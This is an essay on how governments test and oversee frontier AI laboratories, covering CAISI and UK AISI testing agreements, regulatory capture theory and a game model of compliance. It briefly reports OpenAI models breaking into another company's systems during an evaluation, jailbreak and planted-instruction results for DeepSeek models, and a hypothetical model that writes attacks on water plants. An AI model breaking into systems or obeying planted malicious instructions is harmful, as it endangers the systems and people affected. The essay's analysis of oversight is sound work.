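# Government cooperation with frontier AI laboratories and the conditions under which it sustains oversight

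## What governments and AI laboratories need from each other

Frontier laboratories are companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI. Governments want to know what these models can do and how dangerous they are. They also want to use the models in defence and ordinary administration, and to stay ahead of rival countries. They depend on the companies for nearly all of this, and the companies need things that only a state can supply. Since 2023 the two sides have established testing agreements, pledges, contracts and rules, many of them voluntary.

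Governments have to oversee the same companies they work with. Oversight means a government's ability to find out what a laboratory's models can do and how the laboratory manages them, to judge this independently, and to make that judgment affect what the laboratory does. Cooperation can clearly help a government get the information. Whether it helps or hurts the other two abilities depends on its terms, which depend on what each side can bargain with.

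### What the laboratories hold

Government programmes produced nuclear weapons and space flight. AI also drew on publicly funded science, but private money paid for scaling it up, as Buchanan and Collins point out in *The AI Grand Bargain* (2025). Buchanan and Collins, who both worked on technology policy in the Biden White House, describe officials making decisions about a technology that government is not inventing and knows little about. Companies produced over 90% of notable AI models in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of its yearly survey of the field. The most capable models are also the least transparent. For several of the largest systems, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the training code, model size, amount of data or length of training, so officials who want those facts have to ask for them.

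The laboratories also control enormous computing power. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million Nvidia H100s (a widely used AI chip), Google DeepMind 1.6 million and Anthropic 1.2 million, all with wide margins of error. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their chips from cloud companies. A separate Epoch AI count puts the share of the world's AI computing power owned by Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle at 71%. In principle, a government could therefore ask cloud companies as well as the laboratories about large training runs.

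Military and intelligence agencies that want to use frontier models also need company engineers to show them how. Buchanan and Collins write that the Biden administration hired hundreds of AI experts, many of whom have since lost their jobs or left.

### What governments hold

To find out whether a model would help someone build a nuclear or biological weapon, a tester has to know which information is dangerous, and much of that knowledge is classified. *Beyond Corporate Promises*, from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, lists classified datasets for such tests among the things government can offer, along with intelligence about foreign hackers and long experience of running secure facilities. Anthropic worked with the US National Nuclear Security Administration on safeguards against nuclear misuse, and presents the arrangement as a blueprint for other developers in *Developing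 nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership*.

Governments also decide whether the data centres get built. Anthropic has estimated that American AI will need 50 gigawatts of new power by 2028, roughly what Argentina uses; Buchanan and Collins cite the figure, and Buchanan discloses that he advises the company. Connecting that much power requires permits from federal, state and local authorities. Visas matter too, since 70% of the top AI researchers working in the United States between 2010 and 2021 were born abroad. Export policy determines which chips the laboratories' Chinese competitors can buy, and since June 2026 it has also applied to the laboratories' own models.

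Laboratories may value government contracts for more than revenue. Anthropic lists among its public-sector work a $200 million agreement with the US Department of Defense and an offer of its Claude models to all three branches of government for $1. The $1 offer brings in almost no revenue, so the company presumably wanted the users and the standing that comes with them.

Cooperating with government can give AI laboratories legitimacy, which matters a good deal to companies that ask the public to trust them with a dangerous technology. OpenAI writes in *A blueprint for a federal framework* that democratic governments must ultimately set the rules, and that private companies should not do so alone. OpenAI may well mean it, but it also stands to gain. Government-backed best practices can help define "reasonable care" in lawsuits, as CSET notes, and give American officials an argument against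 heavier regulation abroad.

The threat of legislation gives companies a reason to cooperate voluntarily. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes proposals in Congress that would require testing of certain models before release. By joining a voluntary scheme first, a company may hope to make such a law look unnecessary and to influence its wording if it passes anyway.

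Not every government has all of this leverage. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) divides countries into producer states, in practice the United States and China, and dependent states, which are all the others to varying degrees. A dependent state can lose access to a model within days because of a decision in Washington. It also has less to offer a laboratory. Britain can offer skilled testers, and the European Union can offer a large market with binding rules.

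Governments and AI laboratories need each other, so a government that presses a laboratory hard risks losing something it needs. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) observe in *Who Can Say No?* that governments regulate companies they depend on for their operations and, in some cases, for investment and taxes. That dependence is one way regulatory capture can begin, in which a public authority comes to serve the interests of the industry it oversees.

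### The forms the relationship takes

Five arrangements recur, and they differ in who can walk away.

- A testing agreement is a voluntary arrangement that gives a government body access to a laboratory's models for evaluation, often before release.
- A voluntary commitment is a public promise by a company to a government that no law enforces, such as the Frontier AI Safety Commitments that leading developers signed in Seoul in 2024.
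- In procurement the government is a customer, and the contract settles what it may do with the model and what the company must provide.
- Under binding law with negotiated details, a legislature imposes the duty and companies help to work out how to meet it, as with the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.
- By direct order a government uses powers it already has to tell a company what to do, as when Anthropic took two models offline to comply with a US directive, an event that ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) covered.

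The main American party to testing agreements is a small unit of the Commerce Department. The department founded it as the US AI Safety Institute, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, and renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in autumn 2026. CAISI is the most widely used of the three names. The unit's British counterpart is the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI).

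A company can be in several of these arrangements at once, and by the summer of 2026 Anthropic had been in all five. The name of an arrangement is a poor guide to how much a government learns from it. Officials may learn more from a friendly testing agreement than from a hurried order.

### Cooperation without oversight

Suppose a ministry signs a testing agreement with an imaginary laboratory called Larkfield. Larkfield gives six government engineers its next model three weeks before launch and lends them two of its own researchers. The engineers find that the model can write working attacks on the control systems of water plants, and they send the company a memo. Larkfield blocks only the attacks described in the memo and launches on schedule. The agreement forbids the ministry to publish the findings. The minister would rather not publish them anyway, because he is negotiating with Larkfield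 for 40,000 civil-service licences.

Both sides in this example cooperated, and the ministry learned something important. But parliament has not heard about the risk to the water plants, and a model that can probably still attack them is on sale.

Larkfield is invented, but real government testers have the same double role. The AI Security Institute in London says its work with model providers is meant to inform governments about AI's risks and help developers make their systems more secure. CAISI has a broader remit, set out in *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* by NIST, the standards agency that houses it. CAISI is to be industry's main point of contact in the US government, evaluate models for national security risks, and guard American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. The same people can do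 all of these jobs, and helping a company fix a flaw is useful, but that help doesn't settle who decides when the company would rather not fix it.

### The five tests

In *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs*, Anderljung, Smith and colleagues (2023) list six requirements for outside examination of frontier models: access, a searching attitude, proportionality to the risk, independence, resources and expertise. They warn that bad scrutiny can be worse than wasted effort because it creates a false sense of security, and give the example of Enron, the energy company whose auditors failed to expose its fraud. The list applies to any examiner, whether a university, a private auditor or a state. For a government, resources and expertise can be combined into one test of capacity. What happens after the examination, which they treat as part of independence, should have two tests of its own,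 disclosure and consequence. Together with access and independence, these make five tests.

The access test is whether officials can examine the model and the company's records. Larkfield gave the ministry's engineers the model and the help of two researchers, but none of its records. The quality of access matters as much as whether it exists. According to NIST (2026), developers frequently give CAISI versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed, which shows what a model can do when it isn't refusing. Records matter because the model is only part of the risk. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) want auditors to see governance records and training processes and to interview staff, since harm can also come from systems that a company never releases. Unreleased systems are the hardest for a government to reach. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI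 Regulation* (2026) describes a circular problem in the rules, where a regulator needs facts such as training compute and capabilities to show that a system falls under its authority, but cannot demand those facts until it has shown that the system does.

Capacity means the staff, money and time to learn from whatever the company hands over. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that CAISI has $10 million a year, while Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed to spend about $50 billion on computing in 2026, about 5,000 times as much. That ratio overstates the problem, because a tester doesn't have to match the builder's budget. Time may limit testers more than money does. Anderljung and colleagues recommended at least six months of outside examination before a frontier model is deployed, but the voluntary review that President Trump set up in June 2026 allows the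 government 30 days before a model goes to its first trusted partners.

The third test, independence, is whether a company or a politician can alter the finding. On the company's side, Anderljung and colleagues say a developer has to give up some control over who examines the model, who pays the examiners, what they may ask and see, and what they may do with the answer. Anderljung and colleagues also note that whoever grants access can in practice veto the whole exercise. Developers have not given up much of this control. Brundage and colleagues found that developers can still substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use non-public information.

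Unlike private auditors, government testers also have political superiors. In October 2026, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report of plans to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House. Critics of closer White House control fear that officials will soften findings to suit the industry, according to ABC News. Others expect closer control to bring CAISI more prominence and perhaps more money. Both could be right, in which case CAISI would gain capacity but lose independence.

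The disclosure test concerns who else sees the finding. It determines whether parties independent of both the laboratory and the government, such as legislatures, courts, journalists, researchers and campaign groups, can scrutinise both. There are good reasons for some secrecy, since a public memo on attacking water plants would help attackers. Brundage and colleagues suggest publishing a summary or redacted version and giving the full report to the company's board and executives and, in some cases, to regulators. Classification can restrict access much further. Under the June 2026 order, the director of the National Security Agency both sets the secret standard for which models count as "covered" and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that nobody outside can catch a mistake.

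The last test is whether a bad finding changes anything. Rosenbacke and colleagues distinguish answerability, having to explain a decision, from accountability, where the explanation can lead to correction or a sanction. At most laboratories, they write, an outsider can ask, warn or publish but cannot stop anything. Voluntary testing can still lead to corrections. Brundage and colleagues record that American and British government testers have found safety problems that developers then fixed before release, though no law compelled them to. The harder case is a fix that would delay a release by a month while a competitor launches. When Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to pre-release testing in May 2026, officials were not blocking releases, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government*.

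Consequence can also exist without the other four. A government with the right statute can force a model off the market even if nobody competent has examined it. That power falls short of oversight, because nobody outside can tell whether the decision was a good one. The last two tests remain unsettled even among people who favour outside assessment. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds little consensus on how assessors should disclose their results or who should act on them.

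### From Bletchley to December 2026

The present arrangements date largely from November 2023, when Britain hosted ministers and company heads at Bletchley Park, and a group of governments and laboratories agreed that states should help test new models. The language has since shifted from safety toward security and competition. Fortune (2025) reported that when Britain renamed its institute in February 2025, the chair, Ian Hogarth, insisted that security had been the focus from the start. In the United States, CAISI renegotiated its first two testing agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft, and xAI*.

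| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 2023 | Bletchley Park summit; Britain launches its AI Safety Institute |
| May 2024 | Leading developers sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul |
| August 2024 | The US AI Safety Institute announces testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic |
| January 2025 | President Trump rescinds President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI |
| February 2025 | The British institute becomes the AI Security Institute |
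| June 2025 | The US institute becomes CAISI |
| July 2025 | The European Union publishes its code of practice for general-purpose AI |
| Early 2026 | The Pentagon and Anthropic fall out over terms of use |
| May 2026 | CAISI announces agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI |
| June 2026 | President Trump signs Executive Order 14409 on voluntary pre-release review; Anthropic takes two Claude models offline after a government directive |
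| July 2026 | OpenAI discloses that its models broke into another company's systems during an evaluation |
| September 2026 | Heads of leading laboratories call for a slower pace; President Trump asks companies to join a voluntary safety pact |
| Autumn 2026 | CAISI becomes CAISSI |
| November 2026 | The Associated Press reports that CAISI has stopped publishing its research and that its officials recently received a request to report informally to a White House office |

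## Why cooperation can turn into capture

The suspicion that regulators come to serve the companies they regulate is much older than AI. In 1892 Richard Olney, a railroad lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railroad president not to try to abolish the young Interstate Commerce Commission. The commission satisfied the public's wish for supervision, Olney wrote, and the older it got, the more it would see things the railroads' way. Scholars have often quoted the letter as evidence that the railroads captured the commission. *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) replies that the letter shows only what one lawyer with a stake in the matter expected.

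### How an industry acquires regulation

The economist George Stigler went further than Olney in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), arguing that, as a rule, an industry acquires its regulation, which then works mainly for the industry's benefit. Industries ask governments for money, barriers against new competitors, help against substitute products, and fixed prices. Money is often the least attractive of these, because new firms will arrive to share it. American oil refiners could have asked for a cash subsidy but got import quotas, which cost consumers about $5 billion a year. The railroads wanted help against trucks, and in the early 1930s Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served one railroad station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the trains.

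Stigler argues that a democracy allows this, even though voters outnumber oil refiners, because the quota costs each voter too little to be worth learning about. The refiners have enough at stake to finance a politician's opponent. A politician who refuses favours to ten rich industries gains few votes and gives all ten a reason to fund a rival.

Stigler's statistical evidence only weakly supported his argument. He tested whether larger and more urban occupations obtained licensing laws earlier, but more than half of his estimates were statistically insignificant. Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in his own article, though the idea is now associated with him.

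### What counts as capture

Stigler inferred the purpose of a rule from its winners. Almost any rule makes somebody richer, though, so anyone who looks for winners will find them. Carpenter and Moss therefore ask for three things before anyone diagnoses capture:

- an account of the public interest that evidence or argument could show to be wrong;
- a shift in policy away from that interest and toward the industry's;
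- intent and action by the industry, effective enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.

Critics usually skip the last item because lobbying is hard to document. Carpenter and Moss admit that their standard will miss some real cases of capture, but they think false diagnoses are more common.

Moss and Carpenter also treat capture as a matter of degree. Under weak capture, industry influence makes regulation worse, but the public is still better off than with no regulation. Under strong capture, the public would be better off if the government abolished or completely replaced the regulation. In the book's conclusion, they suspect that most regulatory systems, perhaps all, are weakly captured and that strong capture is far less common. If they're right, evidence that laboratories influence a government testing programme is a reason to repair the programme, and closing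 it would need a much stronger case.

Stigler mostly had in mind rules that protect established firms from competitors. Carpenter and Moss add "corrosive" capture, in which an industry gets weaker rules or laxer enforcement than lawmakers intended. Corrosive capture is the kind to look for in a voluntary testing agreement, because such an agreement can't keep a rival off the market, but its testers can ask fewer questions.

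### Capture without a bribe

Kwak (2014) uses the term "cultural capture" for cases where regulators adopt an industry's views because of who holds them. *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* illustrates this with a story from 2010, when staff from the new US consumer finance bureau visited a large financial company. One of the company's executives introduced himself to an employee of its existing regulator, whom he took for one of the visitors, and the employee replied, "No, I'm one of you."

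Kwak describes three ways this can happen. Regulators may trust people they see as members of their own group, defer to people of higher status, or listen to people they know socially. He draws on experiments with people who were not regulators. Swiss trainee officers trusted members of their own platoon more than outsiders, even though the army had formed the platoons at random. In another experiment, people offered more money to players researchers had labelled "stars" after a trivia quiz.

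None of this shows that cultural capture caused any particular policy, and Kwak concedes that in most cases nobody will be able to prove it. The difficulty is clear in his example of a Californian who sued Citibank in the 1990s over late fees on her credit card. While the case was in court, the bank's regulator proposed a rule that classed late fees as interest, which meant that only South Dakota law applied, because Citibank had put its card business there. The Supreme Court deferred to the regulator and Citibank won. One can argue that freeing banks from fifty sets of fee rules makes credit cheaper, even though the rule looks like a favor to the bank. A regulator could have sincerely believed this argument, perhaps partly because bankers did.

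The people who test frontier models and the people who build them belong to the same small profession, and the builders usually earn much more. Kwak's account gives reason to worry about this arrangement even if nobody involved is dishonest.

### A state that wants the industry to grow

The US government had its own reasons to go easy on nuclear safety, whether or not a company asked, because it was trying to recruit companies into the industry. In 1954 Congress told the Atomic Energy Commission both to encourage civilian nuclear power and to regulate its safety. The country had no commercial nuclear plant at the time, and hardly any industry that could have captured the commission. Electricity companies worried about the cost of an accident, so in 1957 Congress limited their liability.

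Companies later lobbied the commission, and it may also have been captured. But its leniency doesn't establish capture, which Carpenter and Moss say requires intent and action by the industry. A mandate to promote nuclear power could have made the commission just as lenient without either.

Industry influence over a regulator and the government's own wish to promote the industry need different remedies. In 1974 Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission and gave safety to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission and development to another agency. This removed the conflict between the two duties, but it couldn't stop companies from lobbying the new regulator. A ban on industry jobs for former officials, meanwhile, wouldn't restrain a president who wants reactors built quickly. CAISI also has a mixed remit, so if it is ever lenient, either the laboratories' lobbying or the government's wish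 to beat China could plausibly be the cause, and each explanation will need its own evidence.

### Why regulators cooperate at all

*Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite 1992) explains why regulators who avoid the risks of closeness by keeping their distance and punishing every breach do badly. Prosecution is expensive, and a mine inspectorate that always prosecutes will spend more time in court than inspecting mines. Where technology changes quickly, detailed rules go out of date. Treating well-meaning managers as crooks also makes them less willing to help. Braithwaite had watched inspections of coal mines and nursing homes, and found that friendly inspectors got information that stern ones didn't. Safety managers would take the friendly inspectors aside and point out hazards that head office had refused to pay to fix.

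Friendliness alone isn't enough either. Ayres and Braithwaite cite an estimate by Chester Bowles, who worked on American price controls in the Second World War, that 20% of firms would obey any rule and 5% would try to cheat. The other 75% would probably comply, but only if they believed the government would punish the cheats.

Ayres and Braithwaite recommend tit-for-tat, following a model that the political scientist John Scholz published in 1984. The regulator cooperates first, gets tough if the firm cheats, and forgives the firm when it complies again. To make the threat believable, they propose an enforcement pyramid. The regulator starts at the base with persuasion, which should settle most cases. It can then escalate to a warning letter, civil fines, criminal prosecution, licence suspension and finally permanent loss of the licence.

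Sanctions of intermediate severity matter because a regulator with only one drastic sanction can rarely use it. Firms know that no government will take a television station off the air for a minor offence. Governments have few intermediate options for frontier AI. A testing agreement relies on persuasion, and an order to take a model offline is close to the top of the scale.

A 1986 study of 96 Australian regulators by Grabosky and Braithwaite found that agencies were more cooperative when they oversaw few companies in a single industry, when the same inspectors kept meeting the same firms, and when many inspectors came from the industry. Repeated contact lets both sides build trust, but it also lets each learn whether the other can be relied on to keep a corrupt bargain. Government testing of frontier models closely matches these conditions because it involves a handful of companies and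 a small pool of experts.

### When a firm will comply

A simple repeated game shows what sustains cooperation. Each year a firm earns R if it complies with the rules, or T if it evades them. Each year it evades them, the regulator catches it with probability q. If caught, the firm keeps that year's T but earns only P in every later year. T is larger than R, and R is larger than P. The firm values a payment next year at d times the same payment today, with d between 0 and 1.

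A firm that always complies earns R + dR + d²R and so on, which adds up to R/(1−d). A firm that evades once earns T now. From next year it earns P for ever if the regulator caught it, and R for ever if the regulator didn't and the firm goes back to complying. Compliance is therefore at least as good when

R/(1−d) ≥ T + d[qP + (1−q)R]/(1−d)

Multiplying both sides by (1−d) gives

R ≥ (1−d)T + dqP + d(1−q)R

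Collecting the terms in R and P on the left gives

(1−d)R + dq(R−P) ≥ (1−d)T

Subtracting (1−d)R from both sides leaves the expected loss from evasion on the left and the gain on the right:

dq(R−P) ≥ (1−d)(T−R)

Dividing by d(R−P) gives the detection rate that the regulator needs:

q ≥ (1−d)(T−R) / (d(R−P))

A firm that doesn't gain by evading once won't gain by evading repeatedly, because it faces the same choice every year.

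With the illustrative values T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and d = 0.8, q must be at least (0.2 × 2)/(0.8 × 2), or 0.25. Permanent compliance is worth 15, and evading once is worth 17 − 8q, which is also 15 when q is 0.25. Scholz's example of a factory that emits sulphur has the same proportions. Compliance costs the factory $2 million, unpunished evasion $1 million, and a fight with the regulator $3 million. With d at 0.8, deterring evasion there would also require a detection rate of 0.25.

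The result depends heavily on how patient the laboratory is. If d falls to 0.5, q has to be 1, so the regulator must catch every evasion. A laboratory racing a competitor to its next release may well be that impatient.

Forgiveness also makes cooperation harder to sustain. The formula assumes that punishment lasts forever, which is much harsher than tit-for-tat. If punishment lasts two years, the required detection rate rises from 0.25 to about 0.69, and if it lasts one year, even certain detection isn't enough. A regulator who wants to forgive quickly, as Ayres and Braithwaite advise, has to detect more violations or punish them more severely.

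### When a regulator will look away

The term q is the chance that the regulator discovers an evasion and acts on it. So far we have assumed that it punishes every evasion it discovers. If officials keep quiet about the violations they find, q is zero, however good their tests are.

Suppose the firm can offer the regulator a benefit b for keeping quiet. It might be a bribe, but it could also be a future job, early access to the next model or just a peaceful working life. Ayres and Braithwaite think the wish to avoid conflict is among the most plausible explanations of capture. If somebody exposes the arrangement, which happens with probability p, the regulator loses L in reputation or career. A self-interested regulator tolerates the evasion when

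b > pL

With b = 2 and L = 10, again only as an illustration, p must exceed 0.2 to keep the regulator honest.

Secrecy lowers p, the chance that leniency is exposed, even when the secrecy is justified. Suppose five outsiders can see the test results, perhaps a newspaper, two legislators and two university groups, and each independently has a 5% chance of spotting the leniency. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 0.23, which is just enough to deter the regulator. If a confidentiality clause shuts out three of them, the chance falls to about 0.10 and the expected loss from exposure falls to about 1, half of what the firm is offering. The regulator then chooses leniency, q drops to zero, and a firm that used to comply has a reason to stop.

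Ayres and Braithwaite also model capture in a way that fits Kwak's regulators better, because nobody has to offer anything. Their captured regulator gives some weight, α, to the firm's payoff and the rest to the public's. If the regulator's own payoffs mirror the firm's, it gets 1 for fighting an evasive firm and 0 for letting it get away with evasion. When the regulator also cares about the 5 the firm gets from unpunished evasion, looking away is worth 5α to it and fighting is still worth 1, so it looks away once α exceeds 0.2.

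They don't want α to be zero. In Scholz's example, a factory might cut its pollution with a new process, only for the agency to insist on the scrubber that the rulebook requires. A regulator who gives weight to the firm's costs would accept the new process, which Ayres and Braithwaite call "efficient" capture. With the illustrative payoffs, α must exceed 0.4 before sympathy alone stops the regulator from exploiting a cooperative firm, and a regulator that sympathetic would already excuse an evasive one. Other payoffs can reverse the order of these two thresholds, but sympathy is still an unreliable safeguard.

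### Letting a third party in

The traditional safeguards against capture are rotating inspectors, narrowing their discretion and giving one agency many industries to watch, but all of these make cooperation harder. *Tripartism*, a 1991 article by Ayres and Braithwaite, proposes a way to guard against capture without hindering cooperation. Public interest groups, such as an environmental organisation or a trade union, would get three powers: access to all the information the regulator has, a seat in its negotiations with the firm, and the same right to bring cases as the regulator. *Responsive Regulation* develops this proposal.

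Under these rules, a campaign group in the Larkfield example would have seen the memo about the water plants. It would have taken part when the company and the ministry discussed what to block, and could have sued if they agreed to block too little. In the game, having the information and taking part in the discussion raise p, and the right to sue keeps q above zero even when the regulator does nothing. But a group can sue only if somebody has broken a law, and a voluntary agreement may give a court nothing to enforce. In a later paper on developing economies, Braithwaite (2005) adds that such groups can make up for a regulator's lack of staff.

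Companies could capture the groups too. Ayres and Braithwaite answer that this gets expensive. With three groups involved, a firm has to win over four bodies, including the regulator, and failing with one can waste the money it spent on the rest. Members can vote out leaders who sell out, and a rival group can take their place. Some campaigners are also close to incorruptible, and Ayres and Braithwaite doubt that any sensible company would try to bribe the consumer advocate Ralph Nader. This answers the worry about bribery well, but it is weaker against shared assumptions, which can spread through several groups without a firm having to win over each one. *Self-interest and responsive regulation* makes a similar criticism of *Responsive Regulation*, arguing that it doesn't take the subtler influences of interest groups seriously enough.

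Ayres and Braithwaite worry more about overzealous groups. A group that depends on conflict may prefer a glorious defeat to a useful compromise. Scholz found some evidence for this in a 1991 study of workplace safety across 34 US states, in which enforcement was less effective where workers complained to the regulator more. Ayres and Braithwaite reply that bad enforcement may have caused the complaints, and that a right to complain is very different from a right to take part in negotiations. They think much of the zealotry comes from excluding these groups. A group that can't tell whether a firm is complying does best to attack it every time, while an informed group can attack only when the firm cheats. If an informed group still goes too far, it has to convince a judge. Studies of worker safety representatives suggested that weakness and apathy were bigger problems than zeal.

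Leaks are the hardest objection to answer for frontier AI. Ayres and Braithwaite discuss a related fear, that a third party may make the other two less frank, and answer in general terms that building trust is difficult but mistrust does more harm. That may be true when the information is about a nursing home's kitchen, but it offers little reassurance when the document is a working method for attacking a water plant. A government could give security clearance to a few representatives of each group. But Ayres and Braithwaite rely on ordinary members and rival groups to notice when a representative has been captured, and those people wouldn't be allowed to see the evidence. Cleared representatives would still be better than none, since p would rise a little, but they'd be much easier to capture than those in the original proposal.

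### What the game leaves out

The game treats the firm as one calculating person. Real companies contain safety staff who want the regulator to win, and they also break rules through incompetence, which no threat of punishment will fix. Boeing's dealings with its regulator involved much more than one firm weighing one payoff. The regulator isn't one person either, and a minister can overrule an honest inspector. L also varies, because exposure hurts an official far more when the public is paying attention.

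The game also treats the government as losing nothing when it punishes a laboratory, but a government that depends on the laboratory does lose something. If that loss is c, the regulator looks away when b + c > pL. With a c of 3 and the other numbers unchanged, p has to exceed 0.5 instead of 0.2 to prevent this. With a c of 8 or more, even certain exposure wouldn't be enough, and the regulator could reach that point without any lobbying by the company.

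Finally, the threat of future punishment in a repeated game can discourage a firm from evading, but it can't undo the harm if the firm evades anyway. That hardly matters when the evasion is a late sulphur report. But if one evasion could cause a catastrophe, a detection rate high enough to make compliance profitable may still be too low, and the government needs to find the danger before the model is in use.

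## The US testing agreements and the centre that runs them

In the United States, CAISI is mainly responsible for finding dangerous capabilities before a model goes on sale. It does this under voluntary agreements with five companies. OpenAI and Anthropic signed theirs in August 2024, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026. The agreements give CAISI good access, but it has much less control over what happens to its findings, and the White House took over some of that control during 2026.

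### What the companies agreed to

On 29 August 2024, CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, announced a memorandum of understanding with each of its first two partners. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the companies would give the institute access to major new models before and after public release. They would jointly research ways to measure and reduce risks, and the institute would work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements. Sixteen companies had already made voluntary safety commitments to the Biden administration, but FedScoop noted that the new agreements went further by letting government staff review the models.

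SC Magazine reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, welcomed the arrangement and wrote that it was important for such testing to happen "at the national level". He said there were many reasons but named only one, American leadership. Another may be that OpenAI would find one friendly federal tester easier to deal with than fifty state legislatures.

The institute kept testing AI under the Trump administration, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, although many people had expected the administration to shift the institute's focus from safety to speeding AI up. A spokesperson told Axios in May 2026 that the agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic were continuing under updated memoranda. The updates reflect instructions from the commerce secretary and the AI Action Plan, the administration's July 2025 strategy. NIST hasn't explained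 which terms changed, so outsiders can't tell whether the renegotiation gave CAISI more access or less.

NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* describes the three newer agreements, which cover evaluation before release, further assessment afterwards and joint research. They also allow testing in classified environments, which CAISI needs when the test questions are secret. Staff from other agencies can join an evaluation, and they regularly give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national security experts that CAISI convenes.

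CAISI often tests models with reduced safeguards, but the models may still refuse some requests. Laboratories typically train a model to refuse dangerous requests and add separate filters to block what the training misses. In tests that CAISI published in July 2026, the American models ran without the filters but kept their trained refusals. Someone who stole such a model and trained the refusals out of it might therefore get more from it than CAISI did.

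### What the agreements leave out

Nobody at the laboratories or in the federal government is legally required to listen to CAISI, as Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* pointed out in July 2026. CAISI can't delay a release either. If it finds something alarming, it can only tell the company and other agencies and try to persuade them to act. Other parts of the government have stronger powers, but they don't have to consult CAISI before using them. CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's model a few days before the government forced the model offline in June 2026, but Transformer concluded that the results had little influence on the decision.

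CAISI's findings may matter more when the government is the customer. NIST lists an agreement under which CAISI will support the evaluation of models that the General Services Administration, the federal government's purchasing agency, buys for a service called USAi. An agency needs no new law to decline to buy a model, so a laboratory has a reason to care about the result, though probably a weak one if most of its revenue comes from private customers.

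NIST has announced and summarised the testing agreements, but it doesn't appear to have released the text of any of them. The public therefore doesn't know several terms that matter for oversight, including how long before launch a company must hand over a model and whether it can object to a draft report or stop CAISI from publishing one. The invented agreement with Larkfield forbade the ministry to publish, and outsiders can't check whether the real agreements contain a similar clause. In May 2026 the Commerce Department removed a section of its website about the agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, and according to Transformer it gave no explanation.

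### What the testing has produced

By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased leading models. The count shows that CAISI has real access to the companies' models, but not how thorough its evaluations were.

The best public evidence that the testing agreements changed something dates from September 2025. According to NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025), CAISI and UK AISI had found security problems in OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems, and both companies then published accounts of the improvements they made as a result. A company would want to make these repairs anyway, because an insecure product is bad for business, so they are little evidence of how a company would respond in the harder case, where a finding would delay a launch.

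CAISI has been less visible since. In the safety documents for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, Transformer found several vulnerabilities credited to UK AISI and none to CAISI. CAISI may have found some that are secret or that the companies left out. Lack of skill is an unlikely explanation. CAISI's staff includes Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment work at OpenAI, and Transformer reports that many people rate its technical talent among the best in Washington.

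Most of what CAISI has published about particular models concerns Chinese ones. Their developers often release them as open-weight models, which anybody can download and run, so CAISI can test them on its own servers without permission.

In September 2025 CAISI compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The best American model solved over 20% more of the software and hacking tasks than the best DeepSeek model, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. The gap in security was much wider. When CAISI used a common jailbreak, a way of phrasing a request to get around a model's safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on that DeepSeek model were also 12 times as likely as the American ones to follow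 malicious instructions planted for them to find.

The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced these results by saying "American AI dominates". The measurements may be sound, but a finding that pleases both him and the American laboratories can't show whether CAISI would be as free to publish one that annoyed them.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) shows more clearly what its testers can do. Z.ai, a company in Beijing, released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, and CAISI finished its 21-page assessment on 8 July. The scores below are percentages.

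| Benchmark | What it measures | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Building attacks from 41 known flaws in V8, a component of the Chrome browser | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| CTF-Archive Diamond | Hard hacking puzzles | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| PortBench | Rewriting software tools in another programming language | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
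| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing real faults in public software | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |

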